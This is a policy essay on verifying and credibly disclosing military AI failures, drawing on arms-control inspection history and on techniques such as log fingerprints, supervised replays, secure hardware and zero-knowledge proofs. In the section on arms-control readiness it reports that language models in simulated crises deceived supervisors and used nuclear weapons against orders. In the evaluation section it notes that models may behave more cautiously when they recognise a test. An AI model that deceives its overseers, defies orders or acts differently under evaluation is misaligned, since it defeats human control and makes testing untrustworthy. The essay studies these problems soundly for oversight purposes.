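Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then realized they could not accept such inspections on US soil, because Soviet inspectors would have gained access to their most secret factories. They later proposed close monitoring of a single factory. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Mikhail Gorbachev had taken office in 1985, and the change of leader may have made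 this reassessment easier. In her recent book, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their missiles and updated the figures every six months, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). Inspectors checked the initial figures in 1988, watched crews destroy the missiles and returned at short notice to listed sites. By May 1991, the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles. In about the first year of inspections, American teams made 245 visits and Soviet teams made 97, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

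Watching a missile being destroyed proves that it is gone, but there may be others. Each side therefore also kept up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories, the Soviets at Magna in Utah and the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and was still allowed to make a similar missile, the SS-25. The Americans installed an X-ray machine there that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside its railway car, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Inspectors could use these measurements to tell the two types apart without learning much about the permitted one.

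Even this narrow test caused a crisis. On 1 March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let a railway car through the X-ray machine because they had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. American inspectors watched the car for eight days. On 9 March, the Soviets took it away and sent two more cars past the inspectors without a scan. The US secretary of state protested, and each side sent a team of experts to Votkinsk. The experts spent five days on details such as how to store the magnetic tapes and protect people from the X-rays, and the machine was working by the end of the month, according to the same Federation of American Scientists history. An agreement to inspect an AI system would need a similar group of specialists, because the parties are unlikely to foresee every dispute about what a test may record.

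The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, Washington complained from at least 2013 that Russia was violating the treaty. In January 2019, the Russian army invited foreign officers to look at the disputed missile, the 9M729, and said its range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit. Russia's defence ministry told RFE/RL that American, British, French and German attachés declined to attend. The Hindu reported that Washington had already said seeing a parked missile would not show how far it could fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

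A state that disclosed an AI failure could stage a similar demonstration by showing foreign officers a working model and letting them question it. This would prove very little about what the model did on the day of the accident.

### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supplies the inspectors, and its governing council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of the council's members vote to do so within 12 hours.

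Governments accepted such a strong right because the convention also provides for managed access, which lets the host shield secrets but still requires it to answer the inspectors' question. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their concern another way.

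Inspectors can learn a lot from limited access if they choose at random what to inspect. Suppose a base has 50 similar buildings and 5 contain banned chemicals. Inspectors who enter 10 buildings at random have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. The same method could test a claim that a chatbot's false answer was an isolated error. If the military has 50 other reports from that chatbot, inspectors could pick 10 at random, and specialists could check them with the sources' names hidden.

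No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW secretariat must stay ready for one and keep members informed of its readiness (OPCW, 2025). A government that suspects a site may not want to reveal how it learned of it. It may also worry that inspectors will find nothing because the host has moved the chemicals, and that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. A state disclosing an AI failure can spare its rival this decision by inviting inspectors itself.

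The OPCW's routine work has achieved more. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all members' declared chemical weapons stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. But the inspectors started from the members' own lists. Syria joined in 2013, and by 2016 its declared programme appeared to be gone. OPCW investigations later established that Syria had not complied and had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute.

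The inspectors made much more progress after a new Syrian government promised full cooperation in 2025. OPCW (2026) reported in April that they had visited 20 locations since March 2025, interviewed experts from the old programme, taken 19 samples and collected about 6,000 documents. In January 2026, the Syrian authorities also handed over 34 sealed boxes with more than 50,000 pages. Syria should possibly have declared at least two of the locations they visited. A military that keeps its own list of AI failures could also leave some out, and a visitor who sees only the files on the list would not notice.

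### Declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987, members have been expected to file yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. In recent years, only around half of the convention's more than 180 members have done so, and nobody verifies the declarations.

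The Soviet Union filed declarations while running a huge secret weapons programme and still blaming the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on bad meat. The declarations did at least create a record that a later government could correct. In 1992, Russia used its declaration to admit that the offensive programme had existed, although Western governments doubted that the account was complete.

Negotiators worked for more than six years on rules for checking compliance, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials said the proposed visits would probably not catch a cheat and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought the draft failed both requirements.

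In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) blame the lack of verification on the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between peaceful and military work. They expect AI to be even harder to verify. If states begin with voluntary yearly declarations of AI failures, participation is likely to be patchy too, and a rival will learn almost nothing from a missing form. If a state declares two failures and is later found to have had twenty, there will at least be a written record of its false figure.

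### The warhead on the *Slava*

Private scientists sometimes tested a method of inspection before their governments would. In 1989, Washington and Moscow disagreed over whether anyone could verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged an experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to find out. Thomas Cochran, the physicist who led the council's team, wrote that the US government opposed the experiment (Cochran, 1989). Gorbachev reportedly ordered the Soviet navy to provide a warhead despite strenuous objections from the director of a weapons laboratory.

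On 5 July 1989, the Americans boarded the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta and placed a radiation detector about 70 centimetres from a warhead in its launch tube. The detector picked up gamma rays from uranium and plutonium. Soviet scientists flew past in helicopters with neutron detectors and located the warhead from about 70 metres. Two other Soviet instruments failed to detect it. The scientists agreed that shielding could hide a warhead from such detectors, so the method could show that a ship carried a weapon but not prove that it carried none.

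The Soviet hosts had allowed ten minutes of measurement, with a KGB officer there to enforce the limit. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, admits that the Americans added extra time for setup and calibration and recorded about 24 minutes of data. They believed this was too little to reveal the weapon's design. But scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory compared the data with a library of American warheads and, Cochran heard, worked out the general type. Cochran thought this did the Soviet Union no harm. A more cautious host might conclude that it can't judge what a measurement reveals without knowing what the visitors will compare it with.

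The experiment did not lead directly to an agreement. When Cochran suggested that both navies store their tactical nuclear weapons ashore, General Colin Powell, the most senior US officer, replied in December 1989 that nobody had found an effective way to verify this. In 1991, the two presidents announced similar withdrawals anyway, without a treaty or joint inspections. Cochran considers the experiment's political effect more important than its physics, because officials and reporters saw rivals do something that many had called impossible.

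Unofficial experts could do the same for AI with much less at stake. American and Chinese researchers might take a publicly available model, have one team cause a failure in it, and see whether the other team could confirm the cause from a restricted set of records. If the second team also worked out things the first had meant to hide, both governments would learn which records to keep closed.

### Why AI is harder to inspect

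Disarmament is harder to verify for software than for missiles. A missile exists in only one place and cannot fly once it has been cut up, but an army could delete a targeting model in front of foreign inspectors and keep a hidden copy. It could also show them a cautious version and load an aggressive one later. Coe and Vaynman similarly contrast warships, which are large and look different from civilian ships, with cyber weapons.

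AI systems also share computers, staff and data with other military work. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that this kind of integration is one of two features that make a technology hard to control, because each inspection exposes more of the other activities the technology is part of. The second feature is similarity between military and civilian versions, since inspectors then need more access to tell them apart. A chatbot that millions of soldiers and civilians use in almost the same form has both problems.

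An intermittent error may also fail to appear while the inspectors watch, and a suspicious visitor may conclude that it never happened.

Explaining the cause of a failure can also be dangerous. Suppose an air-defence system mistook a cargo plane for a missile because of an unusual pattern of turns. If the state explains this fully, the neighbour learns which turns would make the system fire at an airliner, and perhaps which would make it ignore a real missile. American inspectors who learned the length of an SS-20's second stage gained no comparable way to defeat the missile.

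Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Researchers have begun to trace how a neural network reaches an answer, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all specialists would accept. Two honest teams could therefore examine the same model and disagree about why it failed.

### Proving one event

These difficulties are greatest when inspectors have to count a country's AI systems or predict what they will do. A state disclosing a failure has to show only that a particular system did a particular thing on a particular day. It needs good records of one flight to show that a drone strayed by mistake, rather than having to satisfy others about its whole territory, as it would to show that it has no banned missiles left.

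An army's ability to copy or change its software afterwards matters less for that purpose, as long as it can produce the version that was running when the error occurred. If a re-run does not reproduce the error, the original log is better evidence. The state can also repair the fault before explaining the cause, or describe the cause in general terms, as the British inquiry did with the Patriot.

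A visit after the hypothetical drone incident might combine several older methods. The host invites four of the neighbour's officers, who arrive within 36 hours. They walk around the base to see whether other aircraft were ready for an attack. Then they read the drone's log for that flight, with the locations of secret sensors covered, and compare it with their own radar tracks. They also read the logs of three other flights they choose at random, which makes it harder for the host to deceive them with a single false file. If they ask for a re-run, the two sides agree beforehand how many attempts to allow and which outputs the visitors may record. Both governments receive the same report.

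A state could still forge the logs before the visitors arrived, so it also needs a technical way to show that nobody has changed them since the flight.

Proof of one event also leaves some of the rival's questions unanswered. In the Chinese ship case, one honest visit would not settle Beijing's questions about other ships and the tool's continued use. Those questions concern a whole system over time, much like the ones arms inspectors had to answer. The discloser could offer a sample of other reports, or a second visit six months later.

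### Whether arms control is ready for military AI

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that current arms control cannot handle advanced AI models in war. In simulated crises, language models have escalated without warning, and some have deceived their supervisors or used nuclear weapons against orders. No inspector can yet check whether a given model would behave this way in a real crisis. They also cite the analyst Chris Meserole's warning that a state would struggle to calm a rival that mistook an AI accident for an attack, because the state could not explain the failure convincingly or promise that it would not happen again.

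Political conditions for inspection are also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and neither country had inspected the other's forces under it since 2020. If the two governments with the most experience of arms inspection no longer inspect each other's missiles, they are unlikely to open their AI systems to each other soon.

Fujimoto and Benz are less pessimistic about confidence-building measures. They accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to a 2020 proposal by Michael Horowitz and others for the leading AI countries to be more open about military research. Shoker and colleagues went into more detail in 2023, suggesting hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models, and exercises in which experts from several countries look for a model's faults together. None of these measures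 requires a state to prove how its AI will behave in future.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Meserole's warning applies most strongly to promises that a failure will not recur, which no state can yet prove. A state can still document what happened without fully understanding why, as an air force can prove that an aircraft crashed before it knows the cause. Fujimoto and Benz themselves want rivals to agree which parts of a system, such as its code, training data and logs, inspectors may see. For a single failure, a state might need to open only the logs. It could agree on their format with a rival long before either had an accident.

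## Giving technical evidence without handing over the system

A log in an agreed format is of little use to a rival who suspects that someone rewrote it after the accident. The rival wants to know whether this model, given these inputs, produced this output at this time. Taking the system apart could settle this, but would also show the rival how to defeat it. Several techniques answer parts of the question while keeping the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the sensor data and the methods secret.

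Methods for supporting a technical claim without handing over the system work only if the claim is precise. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement to which people can bring evidence and arguments. "Our AI malfunctioned" is too vague to test. "The classifier we registered in March labelled this radar track a missile at 09:12" is false if the classifier, track, label or time is wrong, and a rival can check each one separately.

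### Fingerprints deposited in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. For example, the widely used SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. A military can therefore commit itself to a file by depositing the fingerprint, without showing the file to anyone.

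Each night, the force's computer calculates a new fingerprint from the day's log and the previous day's fingerprint. It sends the new fingerprint to a depository that both sides accept, perhaps a neutral government, which records when it arrives. In the following toy version, each log is a single number. The computer adds it to the previous fingerprint, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits.

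| Day | Log (secret) | Calculation | Fingerprint (deposited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 412 | 412² = 169,744 | 744 |
| Tuesday | 305 | (744 + 305)² = 1,100,401 | 401 |
| Wednesday | 118 | (401 + 118)² = 269,361 | 361 |

Suppose the accident happened on Tuesday. The force gives the rival Tuesday's log, 305. The rival gets Monday's fingerprint from the depository, repeats the calculation and gets 401, which matches Tuesday's fingerprint. It has not seen the logs for Monday or Wednesday. If the force had changed Tuesday's log to 306, the rival would have got 500. A forger could easily find another number that gives 401 in this example, but SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, too many to find a match by trial and error.

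Tuesday's real log would hold many secrets unrelated to the accident. The force can reveal a single entry without the others by arranging the log's fingerprints in a Merkle tree. It fingerprints every entry, then each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left, which goes into the chain. With a million entries, the force has to show the rival only the relevant entry and 20 fingerprints. It should also add a long random number to each entry before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, a rival who knew that an entry was either "missile" or "aircraft" could fingerprint both words and see which one matched.

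The rival can keep its own copy of the fingerprints, since it cannot reconstruct the logs from them. If the force sent them over the AI incident channel every day, they would also provide the routine traffic that keeps the channel working. The depository is still useful if the two sides later disagree about which fingerprint arrived, or when.

A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the log since the deposit, but the log may have been false from the start. With nightly deposits, a force that shot down an aircraft at 09:12 has almost 15 hours to falsify the log before depositing it. Automatic deposits every minute would remove that opportunity, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who wrote the false log before the attack. A faulty or deceived sensor also produces a false log, and the fingerprint will still match.

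A deceiver could also deposit two logs, one that records a malfunction and one that doesn't, and later reveal whichever suited it. The depository can prevent this by accepting only one numbered fingerprint per system in each period. The numbering also reveals missing days, but not a system that the force never registered or an order that an officer gave by telephone.

Researchers have proposed equipment that would make it harder to leave things out of the evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that taps a computing cluster's network connections and records the traffic so it can be checked later. This would suit a data centre that runs a chatbot for analysts better than a missile battery in the field. The host might still run a second cluster with no tap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of a related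 trick, in which a state builds a cluster where only some of the chips follow the logging rules.

### Replaying the failure under supervision

A replay tests whether the model makes the error recorded in the log. The host sets up a computer in a sealed room with no network connection and loads the version of the model that was in use. The inspectors compare the model's fingerprint with the one in the depository. A technician then loads the logged inputs and runs the model. The inspectors see the fingerprints, the output and any part of the input that their own side also observed, such as the aircraft's track. They do not see the weights or the raw sensor data, and the computer stays in the room when they leave.

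The inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged the computer to display the right fingerprint no matter what it is running. So the host can offer several identical computers before loading anything secret, and the inspectors choose one for the replay and another to take apart.

A number called the seed determines a chatbot's random choices. One run with the same model, inputs and seed should reproduce an answer, but in practice it may not, because computers round off numbers as they calculate. For example, an ordinary computer gets 0.6000000000000001 if it adds 0.1 to 0.2 and then adds 0.3, but 0.6 if it adds 0.2 to 0.3 first. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a model's results vary in this way with the software, the number of requests the computer handles together and the order of its additions. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and every later word then depends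 on that word.

*TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, makes replays easier to compare despite this. The system saves a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, built so that small rounding differences do not matter. In tests it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, even across different types of chip. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 2,000-token answer would add only about 16 kilobytes to the log. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that such checks require the weights, the full input and the seed. In a supervised replay the host's own computer has all three, although a company's customers have none of them.

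If nobody recorded the seed, the two sides can run the model many times and count the errors. Suppose Washington had invited Chinese experts to such a replay after the near miss with the Chinese ship. The technician asks the analyst's question 200 times, with a new seed each time, and the chatbot misidentifies the cargo in 14 runs, or 7%. The true error rate probably lies between 4% and 11%, so an analyst who asked the question once could plausibly have received the wrong answer.

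The replay shows only that the chatbot could have produced the answer in the log, not that there was a 7% chance the planned boarding was a mistake. The visitors still need other evidence that commanders relied on that answer. They can learn more by asking the same question about other ships. If the chatbot also reports weapons parts in 7% of ordinary manifests, it is generally unreliable. If it reports none, something in these particular inputs caused the error, and investigators should look for planted data.

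Visitors can also use the error rate to check the host's account of the chatbot's past performance. If analysts had already asked 50 similar questions, the chance that the chatbot answered all of them correctly would be only about 3%, so visitors would have reason to question a host's claim that this was the first error.

A deceiver could try seeds in private until one produced a convenient error. Even if a model failed only once in 1,000 runs, someone who tried 5,000 seeds would have a 99% chance of finding a failure. The two sides should therefore choose the replay's seeds together. Each picks a secret number and gives the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it, then both reveal their numbers and add them up. Neither can steer the sum, because each commits to a number before seeing the other's. The original seed needs similar protection. In Solberg's system, it depends partly on a number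 that the user supplies.

A state could also plant a flaw in the model before registering it. It would then have to rely on the flawed model until it needed the excuse, or secretly use a different model.

### Returning only the agreed answer

Even a supervised replay may reveal too much, because inspectors who see which radar tracks the system gets wrong learn how to fool it. Nuclear inspections have raised a similar problem. Measurements aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* reportedly revealed the warhead's general type.

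An information barrier hides such details. It is a sealed device that takes the full measurement, compares it with a threshold both sides have agreed on, and shows only the result, often as a green or red light. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one to Russian visitors on a plutonium component from a nuclear weapon. The device checked six properties, including whether the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass, and displayed only whether the component passed.

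Building a device that both sides trust is difficult because the host worries that it contains a hidden recorder, and the inspectors worry that it will show a pass whatever it measures. Britain and Norway spent several years developing one together so that each could examine every part. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s because nobody then would have had a reason to sabotage it for warhead inspections.

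For a failed air-defence system, inspectors could use a barrier to check whether the model's fingerprint matches the registered one, whether the log recorded the label "missile" before the launch, and whether the error appeared in at least 5 of 200 replays. They would never see the radar track or the exact number of errors. The two sides also need to limit the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

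Civilian AI testers have already used something similar. In August 2026, Google DeepMind let the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI safety institute test one of its smaller Gemini models. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). A 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that made the software for both trials.

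The two parties agreed in advance which code would run and who would receive the results. But some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises the pilot's technical report. Google's own services also signed the certificate confirming that the right software was running. AVERI accepted these conditions, but a military rival probably would not. The computing overhead was less than 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which would take far longer between two hostile governments.

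### Chips that certify what they ran

Google's pilot relied on secure hardware. The processor encrypts the memory it works in, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The processor also holds a secret key from the manufacturer. When a program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with this key, and anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can check the signature. An air-defence computer could similarly sign each classification at the moment it is made, together with fingerprints of the model and the input.

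*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that runs safety tests on secure hardware for cases where the model's owner and the auditor distrust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that within one to four years, developers could use secure hardware to prove that they had deployed the same model they tested. It left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

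This method adds little delay, but Song objects that it moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to avoid leaking secrets through signs such as its power use. The chips in Google's pilot came from Nvidia and Intel. Beijing would have to believe that the US government could not obtain an American company's keys, and Washington would face the same problem with Chinese chips. The discloser also has the computer, and as much time and equipment as it needs to attack it.

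In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these weaknesses at a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI helped host. According to the workshop summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), certificates from hardware in an adversary's own data centre are unlikely to be enough when that adversary is a state. Current secure hardware is also typically unsuitable for the largest models, which need several terabytes of memory.

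The workshop suggested adding evidence from outside the chip, such as seals that record tampering and sensors that measure power use. These sensors give only rough information, which makes them easier for a host to accept. A power sensor could show that a battery's computer was busy at 09:12 without revealing what it was calculating.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI failure, the statement might be "the model with this fingerprint turned this input into this output". Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Someone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip maker.

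The computer that makes the proof first writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations. The checker tests these equations at random points instead of redoing them all. Suppose a correct calculation produces 1,000 numbers and a cheat changes one of them. Each list of numbers defines a curve, and the two curves can meet at no more than 999 points. If the checker picks one point at random from about 2.1 billion, the cheat escapes less than once in 2 million tries. Real systems make escape far less likely. To protect the model's weights, the computer making the proof also masks the values it reveals with random numbers.

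Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. In the following table, the figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), those for FlashProve from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for Sable from Solberg.

| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights |
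|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 megabytes | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 megabytes | 19 seconds | No |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. Proving every query an army makes would take a lot of computing, but a state that wants to explain one failure needs only a few proofs. Sable took less than seven minutes to prove a calculation over 16,384 tokens, enough for an analyst's question and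 a small stack of documents.

To reach this speed, FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5, this version chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions, so it might not repeat the original's mistake. An armed force would therefore have to use the whole-number version in operations from the start. That may be acceptable, since the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

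Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, also writes that FlashProve by default proves only the one token that follows a passage and does not check random choices. This limitation matters here because a chatbot's false report is hundreds of tokens long. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but against a looser standard.

Song tries to avoid the whole-number version by checking random samples of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. A customer checking whether a company secretly used a cheaper model might accept this, but a rival could not, because changing one word from "aircraft" to "missile" would be enough to deceive it.

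Even a perfect proof does not show when or where the calculation took place. Song says that FlashProve-Next proves possession of a valid calculation, not which processor performed it. This does not matter to a company's customers, because a provider saves nothing by doing the work later. But a state that had attacked on purpose could invent a radar track the next day that its model mistakes for a missile, then truthfully prove that the model made this mistake. The proof therefore has to refer to inputs whose fingerprint the force deposited at the time. The rival should also compare those inputs with its own radar records.

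The software that makes and checks the proofs could contain errors too. Anthropic's team had a computer verify the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the company does not guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match. A recipient with enough experts could write its own proof checker from the published specification.

### Testing each other's models before a failure

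States can also share evidence about a model's weaknesses before anything goes wrong. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) propose this as a confidence-building measure in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*. Governments would exchange results from evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They could also hold private exercises and watch a model's behaviour together. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues argue that if a disclosed weakness later caused an accident, a state's claim that the model had malfunctioned might be more credible.

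The reasoning is sound, because the state described the fault before it needed an excuse. But an attacker could disclose a weakness to have an excuse ready, so recipients should ask what the state did after finding the fault. If it kept using the system near a border without new safeguards, it was either reckless or preparing an alibi.

Shoker and colleagues expect test results to reveal less about how a state built its model than direct access would. A state would still be wise to repair a fault, or stop using the system where the fault matters, before sharing the details. Tests give only a partial view of a large model, because people cannot try every question and the model may behave more cautiously if it recognises a test.

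Double-blind testing could ease states' fear of revealing too much. One state would bring secret scenarios, such as a damaged airliner flying towards a warship, and the other would bring a secret model. Both would receive only an agreed score, which would not reveal which situations worried the first state or why the second state's model failed.

No existing forum brings the main military rivals together for this. The international network of government AI testing institutes has ten members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China or Russia, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In July 2026, the network completed its first guidance on good testing practice. The United States and China could borrow methods from that guidance if they compare their testing, as Bessent said they expected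 to do.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Shared tests are also the best way to support a claim that a state has repaired the fault. Suppose the chatbot that failed in 14 of 200 replays gets all 200 right after an update. If its error rate were still 7%, the chance of a perfect score would be about one in 2 million. But the developers may have trained it on those questions, so the inspectors should bring new ones.

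None of these methods can show what a commander intended. An officer who wanted to attack could have waited for the model to make a mistake and then used it as a pretext. The technical evidence supports narrower claims, and each method leaves a different opportunity to cheat.

| Claim | Method that can support it | Secret it risks | Remaining way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: "The system gave this output at 09:12" | A log fingerprint deposited within minutes, ideally with a signature from secure hardware | The log entry that the state reveals | Write a false log before the deposit, or never register the system |
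| Model version: "This is the model that was running" | A registered fingerprint of the weights, with secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof to link it to the output | The weights, if someone breaks into the hardware or the proof does not hide them | Register one model and use another in the field |
| Cause: "The model misread these inputs" | A supervised replay, with an information barrier if the inputs are secret | The inputs, and the pattern that triggers the error | Plant the flaw in advance, or invent the sensor data |
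| Repair: "The new version no longer makes this error" | A replay on new cases that the inspectors choose, and a fingerprint of the new version | Other weaknesses that the tests uncover | Show the repaired version and keep the old one in service |

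## Backing the account with costly action

Technical evidence reveals little about intent, so a rival will also watch what a state does in the weeks after it discloses a failure. Others have reason to doubt a state that calls its targeting software unreliable but keeps using it. Stopping makes the admission more believable, because a state that was lying would probably want to keep using the software.

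### Paying now or risking a penalty later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a message more credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A state that admits a failure can likewise sink costs by grounding its drones today, or tie its hands by publicly promising to keep them away from the border until it has repaired them.

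In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek added two more types of costly signal by asking when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four types to AI.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example from *Decoding Intentions* | Possible example after a failure |
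|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in test facilities | Payments to victims' families |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | A promise to keep the system off until outsiders have retested it |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | A visit by observers every six months |
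| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Training analysts to do the suspended chatbot's work by hand |

Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults, who read that one country had threatened another over a piece of territory. The threat cost the first country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". For three of the types, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low. If people judge admissions in the same way, most small gestures won't make a state more believable unless they make its promise easier to keep. But Quek's participants were judging threats between unnamed countries, and officials judging an old enemy are far more suspicious.

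Tied-hands signals also depend on someone being willing to punish a broken promise. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that fear of voters mattered much in any of them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. A promise to a rival is stronger if the rival can punish a breach itself, for example by withdrawing a concession it made in return.

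### Signals that rivals misread

Military AI is one of three case studies in *Decoding Intentions*. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner advise governments to consider whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability. They also warn that a government can send a costly signal without meaning to, that companies and governments may count costs differently, and that officials may misread a signal if they don't know the technology well.

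Signals sent at the same time can also contradict each other. Suppose a defence ministry suspends a chatbot in the same week that the supplier announces a larger military contract. A rival may decide that the suspension is just for show, even if the ministry and the supplier never coordinated. Similarly, Washington wants to compare its methods of testing advanced models with Beijing's, but the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its own weapons testing. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder which reflects American policy.

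Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recommend including costly signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with competitors. Rivals could use such talks to agree on what "suspended" means. An army might think it has suspended a model when it stops new queries, while its rival expects it to withdraw every report the model has produced.

### Six things a state can do

| Act | Who can observe it | Cost to an honest state | Cost to a deceiver | How to fake it |
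|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the system | Anyone with radar or satellites, if it is a drone or a ship; almost nobody, if it is software | A lost capability while engineers look for the fault | The weapon it meant to use again | Ground a system already due for retirement, or run the same model under another name |
| Pay compensation | The families, their government and any court involved | Money, and an appearance of guilt | The same money | Announce a sum and delay paying it |
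| Discipline commanders | The public, if the state publishes names and reasons | Experienced officers, and some candour from the rest | The loyalty of people who obeyed orders and may talk | Dismiss junior scapegoats, or quietly promote the officers later |
| Publish the repair | Specialists anywhere | Hints for an enemy about similar faults | The work of inventing a believable fault | Describe a repair to a fault that never existed |
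| Invite observers to the retest | The observers and the governments that sent them | Some secrets, and embarrassment if the system fails again | The risk that observers find the old version worked properly | Prepare a special version for the visit |
| Accept a standing duty to report | Everyone sees the promise; leaks and audits reveal a breach | Embarrassment over future failures | A broken promise each time it hides one | Define "failure" so narrowly that little qualifies |

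### Suspending a system where others can see it

A grounded aircraft fleet is easy to observe. On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force Osprey aircraft crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board. Japan asked the United States to suspend Osprey flights, but they continued from bases in Japan for about a week, and the Japanese government complained that nobody had adequately explained why this was safe. On 6 December, the US armed forces grounded their entire fleet of about 400 Ospreys. The Air Force said a part had probably failed but it did not know why.

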